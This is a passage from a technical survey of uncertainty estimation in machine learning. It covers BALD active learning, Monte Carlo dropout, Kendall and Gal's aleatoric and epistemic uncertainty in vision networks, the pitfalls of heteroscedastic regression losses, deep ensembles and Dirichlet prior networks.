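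A single toss can increase the experimenter's ignorance. If the experimenter starts out 90% sure that the bias is 0.9, a toss that lands tails makes the two biases equally probable and raises the ignorance from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. Heads is much more likely and lowers it to 0.10 bits, so a toss still lowers the ignorance by 0.21 bits on average.

David MacKay applied such measures to the selection of training data in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992). He also did much of the early work on Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value. The 1992 paper derives three criteria for choosing the next measurement, each for learning about something different. All three assume that the right hypothesis is among the candidates, and MacKay writes in the abstract that this "may prove to be their main weakness".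 Mutual information and Senge and colleagues' epistemic degree both have this weakness, because they are low wherever the plausible models agree, even if all of those models are wrong.

The mutual information can also stay high indefinitely. In the example of the coin in the drawer, adapted from Young, it remains 1 bit no matter how often the learner tosses the other coin.

### BALD

Lindley's formula is hard to use with a large model. The learner has to compute the entropy of its beliefs about perhaps millions of parameters, and update those beliefs for every possible label of every unlabelled example. With 1,000 unlabelled examples and two classes, choosing one example to label takes 2,000 updates.

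Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided both problems by computing the other side of the identity, $H(y)-H(y\mid\theta)$. This requires only the entropies of predictions, which for two classes are as simple as the entropy of a coin flip, and the same current posterior can be used for all 1,000 examples. They applied the method to Gaussian process classifiers, which put a probability distribution directly over functions. These models have infinitely many parameters, and Lindley's original expression isn't well defined for them.

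An input scores high only when the individual models make confident predictions that differ, which leaves the averaged prediction uncertain. Houlsby and colleagues therefore called the method *Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement*, or BALD.

The older method of maximum entropy sampling uses only the first term, picking the input with the highest total entropy. That works for regression with constant noise, because the second term is then the same for every input. In classification, or when the noise varies, it can keep picking noisy inputs, as the naive Bayes learner did. If two models both predict 0.5 for one input, but predict 0.95 and 0.45 for another, maximum entropy sampling picks the first input because its total entropy is 1 bit, compared with 0.88 bits for the second. BALD picks the second input because its score is 0.24 bits, compared with 0 for the first.

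### Dropout as a supply of models

BALD still needs a collection of plausible models to average over. In his Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Gal (2016) obtained such a collection from a single network by using *dropout*. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at every training step so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Gal left it on and ran each input through the network many times. Each pass uses a different random selection of units, so it produces a slightly different prediction, as if it came from a different model.

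If pass $t$ gives the vector of class probabilities $\hat p^{\,t}$, the epistemic term after $T$ passes is approximately

$$H\!\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \hat p^{\,t}\right)-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T H(\hat p^{\,t}).$$

For regression, Gal added the variance of the outputs across passes to a constant noise variance. Kendall and Gal later had the network learn a separate noise level for each input.

The justification comes from *variational inference*, a way of approximating a posterior that is too complicated to compute. One chooses a family of simpler distributions $q$ over the weights $\omega$ and looks for the member closest to the posterior, by maximising

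$$\mathrm{E}_{q}[\log p(Y\mid X,\omega)]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(\omega)).$$

The first term rewards fitting the training data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises $q$ for being far from the prior $p(\omega)$. Gal chose $q$ from the family of distributions in which each row of weights is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a learned value. Estimating the first term with one random draw per example then amounts to an ordinary training step with dropout. With a Gaussian prior and wide layers, the second term is approximately *weight decay*, the usual penalty on large weights. On Gal's reading, training a network with dropout and weight decay is therefore approximate Bayesian inference. Gal and Ghahramani extended the result from standard networks to other deep-learning models in *On Modern Deep Learning and Variational Inference*.

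One objection to this reading is that the engineer chooses the dropout rate, so it isn't clear why the spread across passes should measure ignorance. A simple network might predict $y$ by summing 100 units, each of which multiplies $x$ by its own weight, with a dropout rate of one half. If the true slope is 2, training on unlimited data settles on weights for which the predicted slope averages 1.98 and varies from pass to pass with a standard deviation of 0.20. A Bayesian with the same data would know the slope exactly. That spread depends on the slope, the dropout rate and the number of units, and more data doesn't reduce it.

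Gal's defence is that a fixed spread in the weights does not imply a fixed spread in the predictions. Later layers, which the simple network above lacks, can learn to shrink noise from the first layer, stretch it or turn it into practically any distribution. A deep dropout network can therefore represent different amounts of uncertainty, but training will not necessarily produce the right amount.

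Gal also accepts that the dropout rate has to fall as data accumulate. Choosing a new rate normally means retraining the network, which is impractical for a system that learns continuously, so the thesis describes a way to learn the rate along with the weights. Gal tested it on points scattered around a straight line with a noise standard deviation of 1. As the dataset grew from 10 points to 10,000, the learned rates in most layers fell from nearly 0.5 to between 0.1 and 0.2. The epistemic standard deviation also fell, but it was still above 0.5 at 10,000 points, where the standard error of an ordinary fitted line would be about 0.01 or 0.02. A flexible network should give a larger figure because it also has to allow for curves, but the figure should not be 25 times larger.

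Gal warns in his thesis that the estimates are not calibrated and may be on different scales for different datasets. He suggests comparing an input's uncertainty with the values for a held-out set of examples instead of interpreting the number on its own. These problems matter less for active learning, which only requires ranking the inputs.

### Choosing images to label, 2017

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017) combined dropout with BALD and several other selection rules. Their main test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They started with 20 labelled images and used a selection rule to choose 10 more to label in each of 100 rounds. They averaged the results over three runs.

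They compared BALD with maximum entropy and with two other rules. The *variation ratio* is 1 minus the probability of the most likely class, so like entropy it measures total uncertainty. "Mean standard deviation" is how much each class's probability varies across passes, averaged over the classes. The table shows how many images each rule had to acquire:

| Selection rule | To reach 10% error | To reach 5% error |
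|---|---|---|
| Variation ratio | 120 | 295 |
| BALD | 145 | 335 |
| Maximum entropy | 165 | 355 |
| Mean standard deviation | 230 | 695 |
| Random | 255 | 835 |

The best rule needed about a third as many labels as random selection to reach 5% error. In a separate comparison with 1,000 labels, random selection had an error of 4.66%, BALD 1.80%, maximum entropy 1.74% and the variation ratio 1.64%.

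These results are good evidence that dropout can help choose which examples a network learns from, but not that separating the two kinds of uncertainty helps, since the rules based on total uncertainty did about as well as BALD. This is to be expected on MNIST, where few digits are ambiguous. One competing method in the same comparison had an error of only 0.84%, so there was little noise to distort which examples a rule selects when it ignores the distinction.

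The poor result for mean standard deviation is more surprising. This measure takes the square root of the epistemic term in the variance split for each class and averages over the classes, yet it needed twice as many labels as BALD, the epistemic term in the entropy split. Choosing between variance and entropy evidently made more difference here than choosing between epistemic and total uncertainty.

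Gal and colleagues also ran three of the rules with dropout turned off during selection, and the networks learned more slowly. This was bound to happen with BALD, because a single fixed network gives only one prediction for each image, which makes the mutual information zero for every image.

Their second test used 900 photographs of skin lesions, 173 of them malignant. BALD improved the network faster than random selection did. After four rounds of 100 images, the BALD network ranked lesions better than one trained on all the available images. Gal and colleagues suggest that BALD may have avoided near-identical images with conflicting labels, which have high aleatoric uncertainty. This is plausible, but BALD also found malignant images faster, and a more balanced training set could explain the improvement equally well. The test did not include maximum entropy, which would have helped to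 decide between these explanations.

### Naming the terms, and testing them under noise

Researchers applied the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to these formulas in stages. In his thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Gal says that the two kinds of uncertainty together produce predictive uncertainty. He equates epistemic uncertainty with uncertainty about the model and uses mutual information to measure a model's confidence. He avoids the word "reducible" because a more precise instrument can reduce noise too. Gal posted the thesis in October 2016 and updated it in June 2017, so some of the wording may be later than the date on the cover.

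In March 2017, Gal, Islam and Ghahramani wrote that BALD captures epistemic uncertainty, and used "aleatoric" for noise in the data. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* credits them with connecting the words to the entropy split. But the earliest known paper to label both terms of the entropy split is *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, June 2017), which called the average entropy of the individual models aleatoric and the remainder epistemic. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues followed in October with a longer paper, *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, which appeared at a conference in 2018. It gave the variance split alongside the entropy split and labelled the variance terms the same way.

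Their networks could represent much more complicated noise than a constant variance. Besides the input $x$, the network receives a random number $z$, drawn afresh for every outcome:

$$y = f(x,z;W)+\epsilon.$$

Depending on the weights $W$, the same $z$ can have a large effect at one input and none at another, or push the outcome towards one of two separate values. Randomness in $z$ and $\epsilon$ is aleatoric, and uncertainty about $W$ is epistemic. To separate them, one fixes a set of weights, draws many values of $z$ and $\epsilon$, and estimates the entropy of the outcomes. Averaging this entropy over many sets of weights gives the aleatoric term. The total is the entropy when $W$, $z$ and $\epsilon$ are all drawn at random, and subtracting the aleatoric term from it gives the epistemic term.

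Depeweg and colleagues tested this on problems where noise could mislead a learner. In one, the outcome was $7\sin x$ plus noise whose size varied with $x$, and the 750 training points lay mostly in three clusters. The epistemic term was highest in the gaps between the clusters, where new data would help most, but the total entropy did not distinguish the gaps from other regions.

They then compared the two quantities as rules for active learning on three problems, with 150 rounds of labelling and five repetitions. The score was the average log-likelihood of test data (higher is better). On the problem with varying noise, the epistemic rule scored −1.79 and total entropy scored −1.92. In a simulation of an agent that returns to the start whenever it crosses one edge of its territory, the scores were 1.18 and 0.57. On a problem with two-valued outcomes, the scores were nearly equal, at −2.04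 and −2.06, because total entropy and the epistemic term rose in the same places. Separating the uncertainties therefore helped where noise would otherwise have misled the learner, a comparison that was not possible with MNIST. However, the problems were small and artificial, and the networks had only two layers of 20 units.

The separation also depended on how they approximated the posterior. They checked their faster approximation against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that researchers treat as the gold standard for small networks. Only one of the three settings they tried for the faster approximation gave a similar separation. Standard variational inference, which underlies Gal's interpretation of dropout, was one of the two that did not.

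*Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found the same weakness in this type of network. Different combinations of weights and $z$ values can explain the training data equally well, so fitting may attribute variation to the wrong one. Networks fitted with a common form of variational inference reproduced their training data well but divided the uncertainty inaccurately compared with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

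## Kendall and Gal's networks for computer vision, 2017

Depeweg and colleagues tested their split on very small networks. In the same year, Kendall and Gal's *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) applied the distinction to large networks that label each pixel of a photograph or estimate its distance from the camera. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* credits this paper and Gal's two earlier works with popularizing the terms in machine learning.

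Kendall and Gal define aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations, which more data cannot reduce. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model's parameters, which "can be explained away given enough data". Young calls this the most-cited definition in the field. On their conference poster, Kendall and Gal repeat the point from Gal's thesis that better instruments can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. A reviewer for NIPS (2017), which accepted the paper, objected that ignorance about parameters is only part of epistemic uncertainty, because training a deep network almost never reaches the true minimum of the loss and nobody knows how far the result is from it.

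Kendall and Gal estimated epistemic uncertainty with dropout, as Gal had in his thesis. They estimated aleatoric uncertainty by having the network predict the size of its own error, an idea from the 1990s.

### A network with error bars

An ordinary regression network has one output, the predicted mean. In 1994 Nix and Weigend, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, added a second output for the variance. The difficulty is that a dataset contains outcomes but no variances to learn from. Nix and Weigend got round this by assuming that each outcome $y_i$ is normally distributed with mean $\mu(x_i)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x_i)$, and minimising the negative logarithm of the likelihood:

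$$C = \frac12\sum_i\left[\frac{(y_i-\mu(x_i))^2}{\sigma^2(x_i)}+\ln\sigma^2(x_i)+\ln 2\pi\right].$$

For one example with error $r$, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance $\sigma^2$ equals $r^2$. Over many similar examples, the best variance is their average squared error. The squared errors therefore serve as training targets for the variance.

Nix and Weigend first tried this on 1,000 points from a wavy curve whose noise varied along its length. Of 100,000 new outcomes, 67.0% fell within one predicted standard deviation of the predicted mean and 94.6% within two, close to the 68.3% and 95.4% expected for a normal distribution.

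Nix and Weigend's second dataset recorded the intensity of a laser. The only noise they knew of was the rounding of each reading, an error of at most 0.5, yet the network predicted standard deviations of up to 6.92. They explain that the predicted variance is the sum of the noise and the model's own misfit, and they used it to find where the model fit poorly. Where the predicted variance was largest, almost none of it was aleatoric.

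### Discounting noisy pixels

Kendall and Gal's regression loss is the same formula without the constant, averaged over the $D$ pixels of an image:

$$\mathcal L = \frac1D\sum_i\left[\frac{(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{2\hat\sigma_i^2}+\frac12\log\hat\sigma_i^2\right].$$

The network can reduce the loss from a large error by predicting a large variance, but the logarithmic term in the loss grows with the variance. If a depth estimate is wrong by 4 metres, the loss is 8.0 with a predicted variance of 1, 1.9 with a variance of 16, and 2.2 with a variance of 64.

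The predicted variance also determines how strongly each pixel influences training. The gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction, or the pixel's pull, is the error divided by the predicted variance. The table compares a pixel on a nearby wall with one on a distant, blurry edge:

| | Nearby wall | Distant edge |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.5 m | 4 m |
| Predicted variance | 0.25 | 16 |
| Pull under ordinary squared error | 0.5 | 4 |
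| Pull under Kendall and Gal's loss | 2 | 0.25 |

The distant pixel has eight times as much influence on training as the wall under squared error, but only one eighth as much under the new loss. Kendall and Gal call this effect *learned attenuation* and argue that it protects the network from noisy or mistaken labels.

In practice the network outputs the logarithm of the variance, which avoids dividing by zero. Kendall and Gal also used absolute errors instead of squared ones in their experiments, having found that this usually works better for vision. Using absolute errors amounts to assuming Laplace noise instead of normal noise.

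Classification needs a different construction, because a class label has no numerical error to square. A classifier normally computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum. Kendall and Gal have the network predict both a score $f$ and a noise level $\sigma$ for each class. They then draw noisy scores many times and average the resulting probabilities. If $c$ is the labelled class, the loss for one pixel is

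$$-\log\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \mathrm{softmax}(f+\sigma\epsilon_t)_c,\qquad \epsilon_t\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

Suppose a pixel's score for "road" is 2 higher than its score for "pavement", which gives road a probability of 0.88. For simplicity, let the noise raise or lower this lead by 3, with equal probability. The probability of road is then 0.99 or 0.27, and the average is 0.63. If the label is "pavement", the noise reduces the loss from 2.13 to 1.00 and the gradient of the loss with respect to the lead from 0.88 to 0.28. If the label is "road", the noise raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.46. Predicting noise therefore lowers the average loss only where labels often contradict the scores.

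Kendall and Gal concede that such a model is peculiar, because a classifier's probabilities already vary with the input. A network could predict the same 0.63 without noise by reducing the lead from 2 to 0.54. No number of labels for that input can determine whether the network should predict a lead of 2 with noise or a lead of 0.54 without it.

To combine the two uncertainties, Kendall and Gal run the regression network $T$ times with dropout switched on. Each pass gives a mean $\hat y_t$ and a variance $\hat\sigma_t^2$, and the law of total variance gives

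$$\mathrm{Var}(y)\approx\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t\hat y_t^2-\Big(\frac1T\sum_t\hat y_t\Big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t\hat\sigma_t^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

If three passes estimate a depth of 9, 10 and 11 metres, with variances of 4, 4 and 7, the epistemic part is 0.67, the aleatoric part is 5 and the total is 5.67.

### What the networks gained

Kendall and Gal tested the method on semantic segmentation and depth estimation. In *semantic segmentation*, the network assigns every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. For this task, they used CamVid, with 367 training and 233 test images of road scenes in 11 classes, and NYUv2, with 1,449 images of indoor scenes in 40 classes. The segmentation score is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions as a percentage of the area they cover together. For depth estimation, they used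 NYUv2's depth measurements and Make3D, which has 400 training and 134 test images with distances from a laser scanner.

For each task they started from an ordinary network and added the noise output, dropout sampling with 50 passes, or both. The table gives the 2017 scores for three of the datasets, with the best earlier result that Kendall and Gal listed:

| | CamVid IoU | NYUv2 IoU | Make3D relative error | Make3D RMS error |
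|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | 66.9 | 34.1 | 0.176 | 4.46 |
| Ordinary network | 67.1 | 36.5 | 0.167 | 3.92 |
| With aleatoric | 67.4 | 37.1 | 0.149 | 3.93 |
| With epistemic | 67.2 | 36.7 | 0.162 | 3.87 |
| With both | 67.5 | 37.3 | 0.149 | 4.08 |

The segmentation scores were records at the time, but the ordinary networks already beat the earlier results. Modelling both uncertainties added 0.4 points on CamVid and 0.8 on NYUv2, with most of each gain coming from the noise output. Kendall and Gal concluded that aleatoric uncertainty matters more when data are plentiful. The tables give single scores without error bars, and the differences on CamVid are small enough that repeated training runs might have changed the networks' ranking.

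On Make3D, the noise output reduced the relative error by 11% but left the root-mean-square (RMS) error practically unchanged. With both uncertainties, the RMS error was 4% higher than the ordinary network's. Learned attenuation may explain this. Kendall and Gal saw high predicted noise on distant points, so a network trained with this loss would give those points less weight. A few large errors there can dominate the RMS error, but they count for less in the relative error, which divides each error by the true depth.

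The uncertainty maps looked sensible. Aleatoric uncertainty was high at the edges of objects, on reflective surfaces and at long range. Epistemic uncertainty was high for things rare in the training data, such as people in the indoor depth images. In one road scene, the network failed to recognise a footpath, and only its epistemic uncertainty was high there.

Other results suggest that the two measures overlap. Kendall and Gal discarded the pixels with the highest uncertainty and found that precision on the rest improved, whichever kind of uncertainty they used. The precision curves for the two kinds were very similar. They infer that a network that models only one kind partly compensates for the missing one. The laser network, which had only a variance output, had compensated in this way.

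*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* objects to using such curves to judge uncertainty. A model's uncertainty follows from its beliefs, while its precision depends on the actual labels, so the two need not agree. For example, a model can be wrong with low uncertainty on images unlike its training data. The objection holds as a general warning, but the curves do show that uncertainty was a useful guide to error on these test images, which came from the same datasets as the training images.

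Kendall and Gal began their paper with a fatal crash in 2016, in which an assisted-driving system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They suggested that a measure of uncertainty might have prevented it. Their network took 150 milliseconds to process an image, and predicting the noise added almost no time. Estimating epistemic uncertainty with fifty dropout passes could take fifty times as long, about 7.5 seconds, which is too slow for a moving car. They left faster epistemic estimates to future research.

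### More data and unfamiliar images

Kendall and Gal drew two conclusions about how the uncertainties behave: more data removes epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty, and unfamiliar images raise epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty. To test this, they trained networks on a quarter, a half and all of Make3D or CamVid. They then applied some of these networks to NYUv2, whose indoor scenes were unlike the training images. For segmentation, they measured aleatoric uncertainty by entropy and epistemic uncertainty by the variance of the class scores across passes (in thousandths below). The values are averages over all test pixels:

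| Training data | Test images | Depth: aleatoric | Depth: epistemic | Segmentation: aleatoric | Segmentation: epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | Familiar | 0.506 | 7.73 | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Half | Familiar | 0.521 | 4.38 | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| All | Familiar | 0.485 | 2.78 | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Quarter | NYUv2 | 0.388 | 15.0 | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| All | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 | 0.264 | 11.8 |

On familiar images, epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew, by 64% for depth and 31% for segmentation. This better supports the claim that more data reduces epistemic uncertainty than the claim that data can explain it away. If the segmentation figure kept falling at the same rate, halving the remaining uncertainty would take about 14 times as many images. When the segmentation network was tested on unfamiliar rooms, training it on four times as many road scenes did not reduce its epistemic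 uncertainty, which rose slightly from 10.9 to 11.8. Kendall and Gal acknowledge that data from one setting may not remove uncertainty about another.

A second NIPS reviewer pointed out that large datasets often contain many examples of some categories and few of others. A training set of millions of street scenes may still include very few overturned lorries. The average epistemic uncertainty over all pixels could then be low even though the network has learned little about the rare cases that matter most for safety.

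Aleatoric uncertainty on familiar images was less steady than claimed. For segmentation, it rose by about half when the training set doubled and then fell back. For depth, it varied by less than 10%.

The segmentation results contradict the claim that aleatoric uncertainty "does not increase for out-of-data examples". On unfamiliar images, the aleatoric value more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264 for the network trained on all the data and from 0.106 to 0.247 for the one trained on a quarter of it. The same reviewer asked why the value had doubled for segmentation but fallen by about 20% for depth. The claim still appears in the published paper.

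The rise in the segmentation figure probably shows that the network was guessing, although one could defend the claim by arguing that rooms really are harder to label than roads. The network knew only CamVid's 11 classes, most of which don't occur indoors, so often none of them was correct. The depth figure may have fallen because rooms are shallow and the predicted noise was greatest at long range. Neither dataset gives the true amount of noise, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the aleatoric values was right.

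*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that the table and the claim about unfamiliar images are both misleading because of how Kendall and Gal define their terms. They use "aleatoric" both for noise in the observations, which is a property of the data, and for a quantity that the network calculates. The network's estimate of the noise in photographs of a room depends on its training data, although the noise itself does not.

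The epistemic values rose on unfamiliar images in every comparison, by a factor of nearly nine for the segmentation network trained on all the data. But they are hard to interpret on their own, because the depth network trained on a quarter of the data had a higher epistemic variance on familiar images (7.73) than the one trained on all the data had on unfamiliar images (4.87). Each network would therefore need its own threshold for detecting unfamiliar images.

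### Why variance outputs are hard to train

The loss remains in common use. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues note in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) that ensembles of regression networks use it, as does Kendall and Gal's dropout method. Researchers still disagree about whether the mean and variance should share a network. Nix and Weigend let them share some units, and the second NIPS reviewer thought they should perhaps be completely separate. In a 2025 study of how radio signals weaken, *Heteroscedastic Neural Networks for Path Loss Prediction with Link-Specific Uncertainty*, a shared network had a slightly lower average loss over 60 runs than separate ones (3.37 against 3.46) and varied far less from run to run.

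A more serious problem is that the loss gives less weight not only to noisy examples but also to those the network has not learned yet. Nix and Weigend noticed in 1994 that, early in training, the network treats large errors as noise and so learns little from those examples. They recommended training the mean alone first, then fitting the variance to the errors on separate data, and only then training both together.

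Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) showed how severe this problem can be in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*. They trained a network on a sine curve with an amplitude of 0.4 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The network fitted the curve in 100,000 updates with ordinary squared error, but with the variance loss it had still not fitted it after 10 million, and it predicted high noise where its fit was poor.

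As with the wall and the distant edge, an example's influence on training is its error divided by the predicted variance. When that variance matches the squared error, the influence is 1 divided by the error, so the better the network fits an example, the more that example influences training. In a simulation of an object sliding in one dimension, Seitzer and colleagues found that the examples the network ignored were the most important ones, because they contained the physical interactions.

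Their repair, *β-NLL*, multiplies each example's loss by $\hat\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients. The pull becomes

$$\frac{\hat y-y}{\hat\sigma^{2-2\beta}}.$$

With β = 0 this is the original loss, and with β = 1 the mean trains as it would under squared error. Seitzer and colleagues recommend β = 0.5, which gives a pull of 1 for the distant edge above, compared with 0.25 under the original loss and 4 under squared error. On the sliding object, this setting cut the RMS error from 0.0192 to 0.0064. On NYUv2 depth, it improved the error slightly, from 0.385 to 0.379, but the log-likelihood fell from −4.52 to −7.50, so the predicted distributions became worse. Training with squared error gave the lowest error, 0.378.

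Stirn and colleagues go further and guarantee that adding a variance output never harms the predicted mean. They use the squared-error gradient for the mean and prevent the variance output from changing any layers the two share, so the mean receives the same updates as it would in a network without a variance output.

The opposite failure occurs when the network fits its training data too well. If it matches an outcome exactly, the squared error is zero and only the logarithm term remains. The loss for that example is then −4.6 at a predicted variance of 0.0001 and −9.2 at 0.00000001, and it keeps falling without limit as the variance approaches zero. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) proves that, without penalties on complexity, the loss has no finite minimum for a sufficiently flexible model. The mean and the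 variance both need a penalty, because penalising only one does not help.

The strength of the penalties then largely determines what the network treats as noise. Wong-Toi and colleagues found a sharp transition between networks that fit every point and predict no noise, and networks that predict a constant and treat all variation as noise. Good solutions lay in a fairly narrow region between the two. In that case, the data alone do not determine a flexible network's aleatoric estimate, because a small change in a setting the engineer chooses can make the network treat signal as noise. Their analysis reduces the search for suitable penalties from two settings to one.

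*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) describes a third fault. If the mean depends only on one feature and the noise only on another, a network trained to predict the mean may discard the feature that the variance output needs. This can affect Stirn and colleagues' method, which stops the variance output from influencing the shared layers.

Jordahn and colleagues instead train an ordinary network to predict the mean, freeze it, and use held-out data to fit simple variance outputs to each of its layers, since early layers may retain information that later ones have lost. On most of their molecular and image tasks, the resulting predictions had better likelihoods than those of networks that learned the mean and variance together. For one molecular energy, 200 held-out examples were enough.

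Jordahn and colleagues also dispute how common Seitzer and colleagues' problem is. In their experiments, several older methods predicted the mean well if training continued until the mean stopped improving. The predicted variances shrank almost to zero but often kept the right order, so rescaling them on held-out data made them usable. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers stopped training too soon because they were monitoring the likelihood. That may be true of some results, but it can't explain why one network still hadn't learned a sine curve after 10 million updates. Network size may matter more, since Seitzer and colleagues found that larger networks tended to do better.

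These repairs can make the predicted variance a better estimate of the network's error, but part of that error may still be due to ignorance. Stirn and colleagues describe a way to recover the noise alone, but only for certain datasets. Suppose the noise in a depth measurement has a variance of 4, and the network's predicted mean has an average squared error of 1 because the training data included too few similar scenes. On held-out images, the average squared difference between prediction and measurement is 5, so a variance output fitted to those images should predict 5. If the variance across dropout passes is also correct, at 1, Kendall and Gal's formula gives a total of 6, which includes the error due to ignorance twice.

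## Rival estimators of what a network does not know, 2017 to 2024

A network can misjudge a distance because it saw too few similar scenes, or because no setting of its weights would give the right answer. Hüllermeier and Waegeman separate these causes by comparing three predictors: the best possible one, which gives the true probabilities; the best one in the model class; and the one the learner obtained from its data.

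Suppose a patient's true probability of heart disease is 0.80. The best logistic regression gives 0.70, because the model class cannot represent how the symptoms interact. The one fitted to the available records gives 0.55. Model uncertainty concerns the gap between 0.80 and 0.70, and approximation uncertainty concerns the gap between 0.70 and 0.55. More records would move the fitted value towards 0.70 but not to 0.80. Even a prediction of 0.80 would leave aleatoric uncertainty about whether the patient has the disease.

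Measuring model uncertainty would require comparing whole classes of models, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider impractical. They argue that model uncertainty nearly disappears for a very flexible class, such as large neural networks, but that approximation uncertainty is high, especially where data are sparse.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depend on which features the learner measures. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example of two overlapping classes, adding a second feature removes the aleatoric uncertainty. But epistemic uncertainty tends to rise, because the learner needs more data to find a boundary in a plane than a point on a line. Similarly, a table classifier that divides 1,000 patients into two groups using one yes-or-no feature would divide them into 1,024 groups using ten. If the patients are spread evenly, most of those groups contain one patient or none.

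Neither gap covers a change in the process that produces the data. An estimate of a coin's bias is useless if someone swaps the coin between tosses. Hüllermeier and Waegeman doubt that a learner can assess its uncertainty at all if it can't rule out such changes.

### Deep ensembles

The simplest rival to dropout is to train several networks and compare them. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends five. Each network starts from different random weights and trains on the examples in a different random order. All use the whole dataset, because training each on a random resample, as random forests do, made the results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

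Each network must predict probabilities, and its loss must be a *proper scoring rule*, one whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probability is the true one. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, the expected logarithmic loss is 0.72 bits for a prediction of 0.8, 0.79 for 0.9 and 1 for 0.5. For regression, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used Nix and Weigend's loss, with each network predicting a mean and a variance. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the networks' distributions. The law of total variance splits its variance as in Kendall and Gal's method, with networks in place of dropout passes.

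On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a single network misclassified 22.2% of the test images, an ensemble of five 19.1% and an ensemble of ten 18.7%. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. The entropy of the averaged prediction on letters rose much faster with the number of networks than with the number of dropout passes, and dropout still gave confident predictions for some letters. This test measured total entropy, so it doesn't show whether the ensemble separated ignorance from noise. The networks agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1, because networks disagree little about an unfamiliar input when they all classify it as the same familiar one.

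Disagreement among the networks can reveal approximation uncertainty, but not an error they all share. If the patient's five models were logistic regressions with enough data, all five would give 0.70, so they would agree despite the remaining error of 0.10. Averaging can still improve predictions when the model class is wrong, because different models may err in different directions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues contrast this with exact Bayesian averaging, which comes to rely on a single best model as data accumulate.

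An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much compute to train and run as one network. Deep ensembles are still a standard comparison, though. For example, Manchingal's *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) tested new methods against them.

### Second-order distributions from one network

A single network could avoid that cost if it directly produced a distribution over probabilities. For classification, the usual choice is the *Dirichlet distribution*, which has one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ for each of $K$ classes:

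$$p(\theta_1,\ldots,\theta_K)\;\propto\;\prod_k\theta_k^{\alpha_k-1},\qquad \mathrm{E}[\theta_k]=\frac{\alpha_k}{S},\qquad S=\sum_k\alpha_k .$$

With two classes and both parameters equal to 1, the Dirichlet distribution is a uniform prior over a coin's probability of heads before any tosses. Eight heads and two tails raise the parameters to 9 and 3, which makes the mean probability of heads 9/12. The distribution narrows as the sum of the parameters, $S$, grows.

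*Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) trained networks to output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities. With three classes, parameters of 100, 1 and 1 represent confidence in the first class. Parameters of 100, 100 and 100 represent confidence that all three classes are equally likely, as with a known fair die, while 1, 1 and 1 represent ignorance. The last two sets both give a prediction of 1/3 for each class.

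An ordinary classifier cannot distinguish a narrow Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities from a broad one with the same mean, because multiplying all the Dirichlet's parameters by the same number leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Malinin and Gales therefore gave the network explicit targets: a narrow Dirichlet around the correct class for normal training examples, and a flat one for examples from outside the training distribution. They wanted to detect "distributional uncertainty", which comes from a mismatch between training and test data and which they treated as a third kind alongside data uncertainty and uncertainty about the model's parameters.

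In one test, networks had to distinguish MNIST digits from characters in other alphabets. The score is the probability that a random unfamiliar character gets a higher uncertainty than a random digit, so guessing gives 50%. An ordinary network's entropy scored 98.8%, and the spread of the prior network's Dirichlet distribution scored 100%. When Malinin and Gales added heavy noise in training and testing, the ordinary network's entropy scored 58.4%, while the prior network's spread scored 99.8%. This is good evidence that a second-order distribution can distinguish unfamiliarity from noise. But the mutual information from the same prior network scored only 22.3% with noise, so the result depended as much on the choice of measure as on the network.

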